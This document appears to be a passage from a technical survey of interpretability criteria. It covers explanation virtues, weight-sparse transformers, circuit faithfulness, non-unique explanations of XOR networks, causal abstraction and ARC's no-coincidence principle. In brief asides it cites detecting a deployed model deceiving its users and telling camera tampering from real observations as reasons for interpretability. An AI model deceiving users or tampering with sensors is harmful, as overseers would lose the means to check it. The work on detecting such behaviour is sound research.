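The framework supplies formulas so that researchers will measure the virtues consistently, but it has none for lawfulness, and some of its formulas are awkward to use as objectives. One of its three measures of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, which no algorithm can compute in general. Another counts the entities in an explanation but treats complicated and simple entities alike.

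Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation assigns to data that was not available when the explanation was written. If a search uses new data to choose between explanations, that data is no longer new, and a high score on it measures ordinary accuracy. Researchers can hold back some data for a final test, but they can't then use the result to guide further search.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases

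$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. Deutsch's example is the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. Someone could swap in other gods and keep the same predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains the seasons, and almost any change to that account would spoil it.

A search can easily meet this condition without finding a good explanation. A program that makes small edits, keeps the improvements and stops when none remain will, by definition, end on a hard-to-vary explanation. In Hilton's circuit of logic gates, the explanation "the final gate is an OR gate" leaves a total surprise of about 107 bits. Labeling any one of the other gates adds a bit to the total and removes no surprise, so this explanation is hard to vary by single edits, even though the best explanation has a total of 23 bits.

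### Counting virtues and weighing them

Under the framework, an explanation with more virtues is better, other things being equal. This is enough to choose between two explanations when one is at least as good as the other in every respect, but in a search, each candidate would often be better in some respects and worse in others.

Counting an explanation's virtues doesn't work, as an example in *Evaluating Explanations* shows. The framework's "straightforward explanation" is a complete record of every calculation the network performs on an input. It is valid, and it does well on accuracy, descriptiveness, precision, power, consistency, falsifiability and giving a causal chain. It does badly on the other seven criteria, including simplicity and fruitfulness. It therefore meets half of the criteria, though it is no more illuminating than the network itself. The count also depends on how finely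 the list divides the virtues, since accuracy counts again under descriptiveness.

The framework avoids this result by treating simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, but these can conflict too. Suppose researchers have two explanations of the neuron in the medical model, each part of a valid account of how the model works. The short explanation is that the neuron fires for patients over 70. The long one is that it fires for patients with at least two of six listed risk factors, including being over 70.

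| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1 | 6 |
| Correct on 100 patients at the first hospital | 90 | 90 |
| Correct on 100 patients at a second hospital | 60 | 80 |

The two are equally accurate on the original data, the short one is simpler, and the long one is more fruitful. If each entry costs $\lambda$ correct predictions at the second hospital, the short explanation wins when

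$$60 - \lambda > 80 - 6\lambda, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda > 4.$$

The framework doesn't supply this number. It allows researchers to make different trade-offs for different uses, so the choice again depends on the purpose. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient might reasonably prefer the short explanation, while an engineer who is about to edit the neuron should prefer the long one.

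A search could try to do without weights by preferring whichever of two explanations wins on more of the important virtues. With three explanations, this can go round in circles:

| Virtue | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A | B | C |
| Fruitfulness | B | C | A |
| Accuracy | C | A | B |

Explanation A can beat B on two of three virtues while B beats C on two and C beats A on two. A program that kept the winner of each comparison could then keep replacing one explanation with another forever.

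Researchers could instead use a task to learn how much weight to give each virtue. For example, they could give doctors explanations with different mixtures of virtues, record which ones help them catch errors, and fit weights that predict the results. The search could then score explanations by their virtues instead of testing each one on doctors. But the weights would be right only for that task, those doctors and explanations like the ones tested, and a long search would soon produce explanations unlike any of them.

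## Training models to meet a chosen criterion

Researchers can also choose a criterion first and then look for a model that meets it, instead of explaining an existing model. For example, if a short list of yes/no questions predicts heart disease as well as an opaque network does, a hospital can use the list, and nobody has to explain the network.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the general form of this approach:

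$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f), \quad \text{subject to InterpretabilityConstraint}(f).$$

The search chooses a model $f$ from a family $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees (models that apply a series of yes/no tests and make a prediction at the end of each path, called a leaf). The loss measures how badly the model predicts each training example $z_i$. The penalty increases with something that makes a model harder to follow, such as the number of leaves in a tree, and $C$ sets the penalty's weight. The constraint is a condition the model must meet even if that makes it less accurate, for example that the predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises.

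Like the score for descriptions of a neuron, this adds a penalty to the errors, but the search now changes the model instead of its description.

Rudin and colleagues argue that the penalty and constraints have to come from the field where the model will be used. For a table of patient data, they usually include sparsity, meaning that the model uses few variables or rules. For photographs they usually don't, since a model that looked at only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. A model that compares parts of an image with parts of typical examples might be easier. Rudin and colleagues also warn that a model can minimise this expression and still not be interpretable enough to use.

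Some researchers see no evidence that interpretable models are less accurate in general. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, can require over 130 variables, yet it doesn't seem to be more accurate than a small decision tree that uses a couple of them. Many problems have a large number of models that are about equally accurate, so some of those models are probably simple.

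Finding those models can be hard. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best decision tree, so older algorithms add one question at a time and never go back to fix a bad one. On a standard dataset, one of these algorithms produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69% of new cases. A newer algorithm that optimises the whole tree found one with nine leaves that was right on 73%. Someone who had seen only the first tree might have wrongly blamed decision trees rather than the algorithm's search.

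Extra requirements can make the search even harder. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a scoring system that a doctor can add up by hand. A standard statistical model is easy to fit, but fitting becomes very difficult if the model may use only a few variables and every coefficient must be a whole number between −10 and 10. Ten variables already allow $21^{10}$ (about 17 trillion) combinations of coefficients, and an algorithm can't search them by making small adjustments.

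### Language models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied the idea to small language models that write Python code. (Leo Gao, the lead researcher, also defends the aim of fully understanding networks.) They required most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with nearly all the weights in use and tightened the limit over roughly the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

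Each neuron in a sparse model can read from only a few of the channels that carry information between layers, whereas a neuron in an ordinary, dense model can read from all of them. This restriction makes the sparse model less likely to spread one concept across many channels.

The constraint concerns weights, so Gao and colleagues still had to check whether it led to simpler circuits. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for a small circuit by giving every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a shared channel. When a switch is off, the node's activation stays at its average over the training data. The search minimises

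$$\text{loss on the task} + k \times \text{number of nodes left on},$$

and then trims the result to the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. At that loss, the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The size of the circuit is the number of edges, meaning non-zero weights that connect its nodes.

On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and a later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. When Gao and colleagues disabled only the nodes in a circuit, the model did much worse on that circuit's task.

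These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million weights, but at most 90% of them are zero.

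Weight-sparse models take a lot of compute to train, mainly because chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues doubt that their method can ever produce a frontier model. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

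### Getting the property without the understanding

The number of non-zero weights is a convenient criterion because a program can enforce it exactly at every training step. This guarantees a sparse model, but people may not understand it. Gao and colleagues say that even circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability". They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, checking that a person could follow it.

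Another measure gave a different answer about how sparse a model should be. It tests whether a circuit still works when each node's activation is replaced with one of two values. If it does, an explanation only has to cover when each node is on or off, not how strongly it is active. Models with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits, but models with more non-zero weights tended to work better after this replacement. The results were noisy, but a researcher who cares about both measures can't simply make the model as sparse as possible.

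Counting edges can also exaggerate how much simpler a circuit has become. If 20 neurons each read from the same 20 channels, a dense model has 400 edges between them. A sparse model could use the same 40 nodes with only 25 edges. Its circuit would be 16 times smaller by edge count, but there would still be 40 nodes to understand.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found something similar in image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a trained model's weights, then trained it further to recover some of the lost accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separate groups. At 90%, the circuits contained about a ninth as many weights as the original model's circuits, but slightly more nodes. The original circuits used 15% of all nodes on average.

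Zhang removed weights only after training, whereas Gao and colleagues limited them throughout training. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the benefit of sparse training to this difference, because a model that is sparse throughout training has to learn to use its few connections. Drori (2026) found some support for this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which repeated the language-model experiment on simple stories and measured circuit size in nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

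Drori also found, more worryingly, that many of these circuits did not match what the models were doing. In one nonsensical test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search should not have found a good circuit for this task, but it found one of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took only about ten nodes.

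Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. Drori used only sentences with one male and one female name to search for circuits. A circuit can get all of these right by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, or the one that doesn't match the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences.

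Part of the problem is a step in the network that rescales activations to a standard size. When the search switches off most nodes, this step amplifies the few that remain, so they can appear to do a computation that normally takes many nodes. Holding the scale fixed made the circuits much larger but did not fully solve the problem. Drori had also set the activations of switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that the averages would have been more faithful.

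Drori blames the search for circuits and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. That is fair, but it means sparse training still requires a good criterion for explanations. Unlike a decision tree, a sparse language model is too large to serve as its own explanation, so researchers still have to search it for circuits and decide which ones to believe.

### Richer criteria

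One response is to state more fully what makes a model explainable. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test that treats a model as a graph of calculations. Someone who claims the model is explainable has to divide the graph into parts and annotate each part with a claim about what it does and evidence for that claim. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, as long as the intended audience accepts that kind of evidence.

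The annotations must cover every node, and further annotations must explain how the parts combine, until a single annotation covers the whole model. For example, if one part computes the risk from age and another computes the risk from blood pressure, somebody has to say whether the model adds or multiplies the two. A model that meets these conditions is inherently explainable, though one that doesn't might still be explainable in some other way.

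Merry and colleagues argue that small linear regressions and decision trees pass the test. They applied the full test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. PREDICT has 12 predictors and three interactions between them. The explanation has 12 annotations for the predictors, four that combine them into groups such as demographics, and one for the whole model. According to the annotation for age, each extra year raises the risk by 7 to 8%. Merry and colleagues drafted the annotations with generative AI and then checked them by hand.

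PREDICT is a good example of a complete explanation, but most people would already have called a model of this kind explainable. Harder cases show how much the test depends on its audience. In a regression with 10,000 variables, "all of these add up" is a true account of how the parts combine. Merry and colleagues accept that this account is formally valid, but say it would fail to explain the model to most audiences.

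They reject dense networks because there are too many ways to divide them. Even a tiny one with 336 connections has $2^{336}$ possible subsets of connections, or about $10^{101}$. But if each neuron in that network took input from only three others, there would still be 99 connections and about $10^{30}$ subsets, which is also far too many to check. Besides, someone could annotate each neuron with "adds up its inputs, using these weights, and applies this function" without searching the subsets at all. Those annotations are true and cover every node, much like the record of every calculation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss. A program that checked only coverage would accept them, even though people would reject them as useless.

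A training procedure could reward coverage, which is easy to achieve without explaining anything, or it could have an audience judge every candidate model. Merry and colleagues do not propose training models to pass their test. They note that the test doesn't measure how good or useful an explanation is, and that writing and checking the annotations takes a lot of time.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, offer a criterion that a computer can apply without help, which is whether a short description can identify when a single weight matters. A language model looks at the places where removing the weight changes the network's predictions most and writes a small program that picks out similar places, such as the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

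To score the program, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the program says it matters. Recovery is the share of the damage that this undoes. They also restore the weight only in all the other places, and call the share undone there the inverse. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse}).$$

If the first test undoes 90% of the damage and the second undoes 10%, the score is 0.9. A program that picked out every word would get a perfect score, so any program that picks out more than half of the words is rejected. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75. The strictest version of the test requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

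| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On one new sample | Reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21% | 17% | 10% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights, so the sparse models don't score higher just for having more zeros. They are better evidence for sparse training than circuit size is, because they don't depend on the search that Drori criticised. But most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still fail, and a description that passes specifies when a weight matters but not what it does.

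Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train models to raise this percentage. That would take far more computation than limiting the number of weights. They generate 100 candidate programs for each weight, so a single measurement of a model with 50,000 non-zero weights would need five million programs, each with two test runs. Checking a random sample of 500 weights would still take 50,000 programs, and training needs feedback over thousands of steps. The percentage also varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the programs, although the order of the four networks stayed the same. A network trained on this score could therefore end up suited to the way one particular language model writes programs.

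### What successful models can teach

Researchers can start with an imperfect criterion. Rudin and colleagues recommend training many models that meet the known constraints and asking experts to choose among them. The experts' reasons then help improve the criterion for the next round.

There are signs that this can work for neural networks too. In the test that allowed each node only two values, some nodes failed even though people could understand them. One node tracked brackets and had three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. A researcher whose criterion required every node to be on or off could learn from this node that the rule was too strict.

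The same circuit suggests adding a test of whether an explanation predicts new mistakes. Successful predictions of this kind are a much better sign of understanding than a low number of edges. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did.

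But this kind of learning requires many models to compare. Decision trees take so little compute that experts can look at dozens, while each sparse language model takes hundreds of times more compute than a dense one. The experts also see only models that score well on the current criterion. If some kinds of computation are easy to understand but need many connections, sparse training will rarely produce examples of them to learn from.

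### Explaining the model people already use

Even a perfectly understood new model may not explain an old one. This is no drawback for Rudin and colleagues, who want people making high-stakes decisions to replace opaque models wherever possible. The limitation matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a deployed language model is deceiving its users and can't replace it with one that costs hundreds of times as much to run.

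Even a new model made by further training the old one can work differently. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2 further so that its attention heads used fewer connections, then compared the most important heads before and after on the John and Mary task and the task about years. Only about 40 to 50% were the same. The researchers had not tried to preserve the original circuits, and they concluded that the model had partly reorganised its computation.

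To connect the two kinds of model directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. The training rewards accurate predictions when one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest. They then found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

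They also found that dense models of similar ability make mistakes on long lists, as they had predicted from the sparse circuit. This is encouraging, although two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Gao and colleagues call the results with bridges preliminary, and suggest saving computation by training a bridged model only on an important type of behaviour, such as deception. Such a model would be a very detailed proposed explanation of the dense one. Before relying on it, researchers would still need to decide how closely the two must match, and on which inputs.

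## Whether the criteria pick out one explanation

Several incompatible explanations can match a network equally well. An automated search then returns whichever it reaches first, so its answer depends partly on where it started. A set of criteria has identifiability if only one explanation meets it, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

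### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are two natural ways to build it from simpler steps:

- The "not both" account is $(a \text{ or } b)$ and not $(a \text{ and } b)$. Its steps are "at least one" and "both".
- The "one alone" account is $(a \text{ and not } b)$ or $(b \text{ and not } a)$. Its steps are "only $a$" and "only $b$".

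| $a$ | $b$ | At least one | Both | Only $a$ | Only $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accounts give the same outputs on all four inputs, so outputs alone can't show which is right, but interventions sometimes can. Suppose a network has two internal neurons, one for each step, and the output depends only on them. An experimenter runs the network on (0, 0) but gives one neuron the value it has on (0, 1), then repeats this with the value it has on (1, 0). The number of times the output changes is enough to choose between the accounts. The output changes to 1 both times if the neuron carries "at least one", never changes if it carries "both", and changes exactly once if it carries "only $a$" or "only $b$".

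The experimenter can't tell the two accounts apart by swapping both neurons together, because under either account the output would match that of the run the swapped values came from.

In some networks, no intervention can decide between the two accounts, because the network computes both sets of steps, one after the other. Suppose a network has two hidden layers. The first has three neurons, which carry "at least one", "both" and a copy of $a$. In the second layer, one neuron fires if "at least one" is true, "both" is false and $a$ is 1, so it means "only $a$". Another fires under the same conditions except that $a$ is 0, so it means "only $b$". The output is 1 if either fires. Swapping "at least one" or "both" in the first layer always has the effect that the "not both" account predicts, and swapping neurons in the second layer always has the effect that the "one alone" account predicts.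 The accounts conflict only if somebody presents each as the whole algorithm, but a search for a single algorithm would present whichever account it found first in that way.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often such ties occur. They call two explanations incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but differ in the algorithm or in which parts of the network carry it out. They trained networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

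Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They tried every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept those whose outputs were still all correct. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, and accepted a label if a threshold could divide the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that matched the gate.

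The other strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry its steps. The test is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). For each step, the experimenter runs the network on a base input $b$, swaps in the relevant neurons' values from a source input $s$, and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap. With $N$ possible inputs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\big(\text{number of pairs } (b, s) \text{ on which the two outputs match}\big).$$

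Each step of XOR is tested on 16 pairs of inputs. If a neuron carries "only $a$" but is tested as "at least one", the predicted and actual outputs differ on six pairs, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 62.5%. Méloux and colleagues accepted only explanations with an IIA of 100%.

In the main example, 85 circuits passed, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the other strategy, the researchers tried only the "not both" and "one alone" accounts. Both passed in the same network, and there were 159 ways to place them.

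Some of this variety is superficial. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and these use only six sets of thresholds. Interpretations with the same thresholds assign every neuron the same 0 or 1 on every input, so they can differ only in what a gate would do with a combination that never arises, such as "both" being true while "at least one" is false. An experimenter could create that combination by intervention, but this criterion doesn't require it. The choice of thresholds is more substantial, because a neuron can have three levels of activity, and somebody has to decide whether the middle level counts as 0 or 1.

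The interventions were much more selective. This second network had 114,230 interpretations across all its circuits, but only four of the 56 XOR formulas tested reached an IIA of 100%, with 12 placements in total. All four formulas are built from "at least one", "both" and their opposites, which excludes the "one alone" account. Two of the four differ only in which activations count as 1, so they are hardly rival explanations. A stricter criterion can therefore come close to picking out one algorithm in one network and still accept two quite different ones in another.

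When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Among networks with at least one explanation, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions.

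These are toy networks, and checking every circuit in a large network is impossible. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for alternative circuits in pre-trained language models from three families, by testing every subset of each group of neurons that a researcher might report as responsible for an answer. Alternative circuits are common when the model's confidence in its answer is low, and less common when it is high. This suggests that ties are a problem in ordinary models too, but perhaps a smaller one for behaviour that a model performs reliably.

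These results cast the most doubt on approximate scores for circuits, because a search that rewards faithfulness and small size, as ACDC does, may have thousands of equally good circuits to choose from. The results also weaken the case for grading AI agents against published explanations, since an agent can lose marks for finding a different explanation that passes the same tests. The experiment with several functions suggests that training can reduce the number of equally good explanations, which is slightly encouraging for researchers who train models to be explainable.

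### Any algorithm fits if the mapping is free

IIA is a practical test for causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose as a theoretical foundation for interpretability. Their theory covers circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and causal scrubbing, among other methods. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and interventions on the two have matching effects:

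$$\tau(\text{network after intervention } I) = \text{algorithm after the intervention corresponding to } I.$$

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, gives each variable a separate block of the network.

Networks often spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers usually transform a layer before looking for blocks. They apply a reversible function $\phi$, the alignment map, to the layer's activations $h$, swap one block of the result, and transform everything back:

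$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) \text{ with one block taken from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

In most studies $\phi$ is linear, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, for interventions that use values arising from real inputs, if five assumptions hold:

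- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. The second, that every input leaves distinct activations, lets a sufficiently flexible map recover the whole input and calculate every step of the algorithm from it. The third, that every output is reachable, lets the map then choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The algorithm's computation therefore happens in the map, and the network only has to output the result. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if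 its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

They also tested untrained networks, which the theorem doesn't cover because such networks don't solve the task. In one task, which resembled the John and Mary sentences, the algorithm's only intermediate step records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained non-linear maps to align this algorithm with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a powerful enough map gave nearly perfect results before and after that point.

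Even when a map provably exists, training may not find one, and a map that it does find may not work on new data. IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. In a different task, IIA for one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity.

This result most damages the plan to define explanation first, if the definition is causal abstraction with no limit on the mapping. A checker for that definition would accept an explanation of how a random network does something it can't do. The criterion would also be useless for training explainable models, because an untrained network already meets it. The result is less of a problem for ARC's surprise accounting, because it would count the choices built into the mapping as part of the explanation. A mapping that simply stored the right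 activations for each case would add about as many bits as it saved, like the list of 50 words.

### If every explanation predicts the same behaviour

One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Méloux and colleagues discuss this reply sympathetically. They cite a dispute over a method for locating an algorithm's steps in a network. Critics warned that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

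On this view, the five-neuron network for XOR isn't troubling, because both accounts predict every output and someone who wants to change the output can use either layer.

Explanations that agree on the inputs researchers have tested may disagree elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only $B$. If something unusual happens and $B$ is 1 while $A$ is 0, the network outputs 1. Someone who had explained the normal behaviour by $B$ would think this output had its usual cause, while someone who had explained it by $A$ would see an anomaly.

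This matters for Christiano's original purpose of telling a real face in front of a camera from a picture put there by someone tampering with the camera. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is about the risk of choosing actions whose predicted outcomes look good when we can't tell which outcomes are actually good. If a search can return either the $A$ explanation or the $B$ explanation, whether an alarm goes off depends on luck.

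*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, which supports the reply. But its own competing circuits were not functionally interchangeable when tested. Researchers therefore have to check whether rival explanations make the same predictions, and the definition has to specify which predictions count.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes that specification explicit. Researchers choose a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, including questions about interventions, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error $D$. The loss of an explanation $e$ is

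$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer to } q \text{ according to } e)\big].$$

The criteria pick out one explanation if all those with the lowest loss are the same, apart from differences the researchers agreed in advance to ignore. If several different explanations tie, researchers should report all of them rather than pick one arbitrarily. But nobody could read a report with 45,543 explanations unless someone first grouped those that differ only superficially.

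*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also uses equivalence instead of strict uniqueness. It notes that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so one circuit must have several interpretations, including the circuit itself.

People who judge explanations by their purpose can accept all this most easily, because the purpose determines which questions an explanation has to answer. A doctor checking a model's recommendation may not care which of two neurons encodes the patient's age, but an engineer about to delete one of those neurons does.

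### Restricting the mapping

Another reply is to forbid the elaborate mappings that made Sutter and colleagues' result possible. Their own experiments give this some support. With a linear map, the largest Pythia model's IIA tracked the model's ability during training and came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained. But the linear map sometimes did better than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

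Allowing only linear maps adds to the definition the claim that networks represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there are no known cases in which a pre-trained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, but it cites small recurrent networks that do so when they learn to repeat sequences. If the claim is false for some variable, the checker will reject a correct explanation. If researchers then allow more flexible maps, they have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this.

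*Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even some linear maps are too permissive. They can connect causally unrelated features so that the features together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps limited to rotations were less prone to this, but they failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

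Restricting the mapping also does little to break the ties that Méloux and colleagues found. They mapped each step to particular neurons without transforming the layer, which is stricter than allowing any rotation, and still found 159 placements in one network. A restriction can prevent a search from finding an explanation for a network that does nothing, but it can still leave more than one explanation for a network that works.

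Requiring the map to work on new kinds of data, such as unfamiliar names, seems a better addition. This requirement assumes nothing about how the network stores information, and the maps for untrained models would have failed it. The definition would then have to specify which new data an explanation must cover.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

Scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the data equally well, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi include it in their list of virtues. For XOR, the result depends on whether "not" counts as a logic gate. If it does, the "not both" account needs four gates and the "one alone" account needs five, but otherwise both need three. Méloux and colleagues found that they could not use simplicity to single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that researchers should reject an entirely different explanation because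 it has one more node.

In the network with nodes $A$ and $B$, simplicity can't break the tie between the two smallest circuits, because each contains one node and swapping the nodes leaves the network unchanged. Any preference that treats the nodes alike must rank the two circuits equally. A rule that always picks the lower-numbered node would break the tie, but only by relying on the numbering.

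Both of the smallest circuits are also incomplete. If an experimenter sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit that contains only $B$ predicts 0, because $A$ has no effect in that circuit. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit that contains only $A$. Only the circuit that contains both nodes passes both tests, and a preference for small circuits would have excluded it.

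Adding interventions therefore works better here than preferring simpler explanations. If at least one permitted explanation predicts the result of every intervention exactly, adding interventions can remove explanations from the tied set but never add any. A preference for simplicity can still help against lookup tables and overcomplicated mappings, where the problem is that too many explanations are permitted. It works poorly for redundant pathways because it favours explanations that leave one of them out.

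With two nodes, the interventions to try are obvious. But in a large network, a redundant pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it. To rule out rival explanations, a search would have to look for those interventions as well as the explanations.

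## What finding an explanation would cost

Even a definition that singled out one explanation might not help a program find it. Christiano's hope for automated search relies on three claims: that a reasonably short explanation exists, that a computer can check it quickly, and that a computer can find it quickly. Some of these can be true while others are false. If someone multiplies two 300-digit primes, the primes are a short explanation of where the product came from, and a computer can check them with one multiplication. But nobody knows how to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

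Researchers can choose a definition that makes checking cheap. They can't choose whether networks have short explanations, or whether a search will reach them.

### Why ARC expects explanations to exist

ARC bases its belief that explanations exist on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of $\pi$, mathematicians would expect someone to find out why, even if nobody could prove it. In a real example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians can explain this informally, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

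ARC applies the principle to trained networks because they make far fewer errors than networks with random weights. This difference would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in a trained network's structure accounted for it.

The principle allows some unlikely events to have no explanation. Hilton gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and has a 1% chance of happening. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities that take 10 bits to specify, so about ten of them should happen by chance. Only a much larger number would need an explanation.

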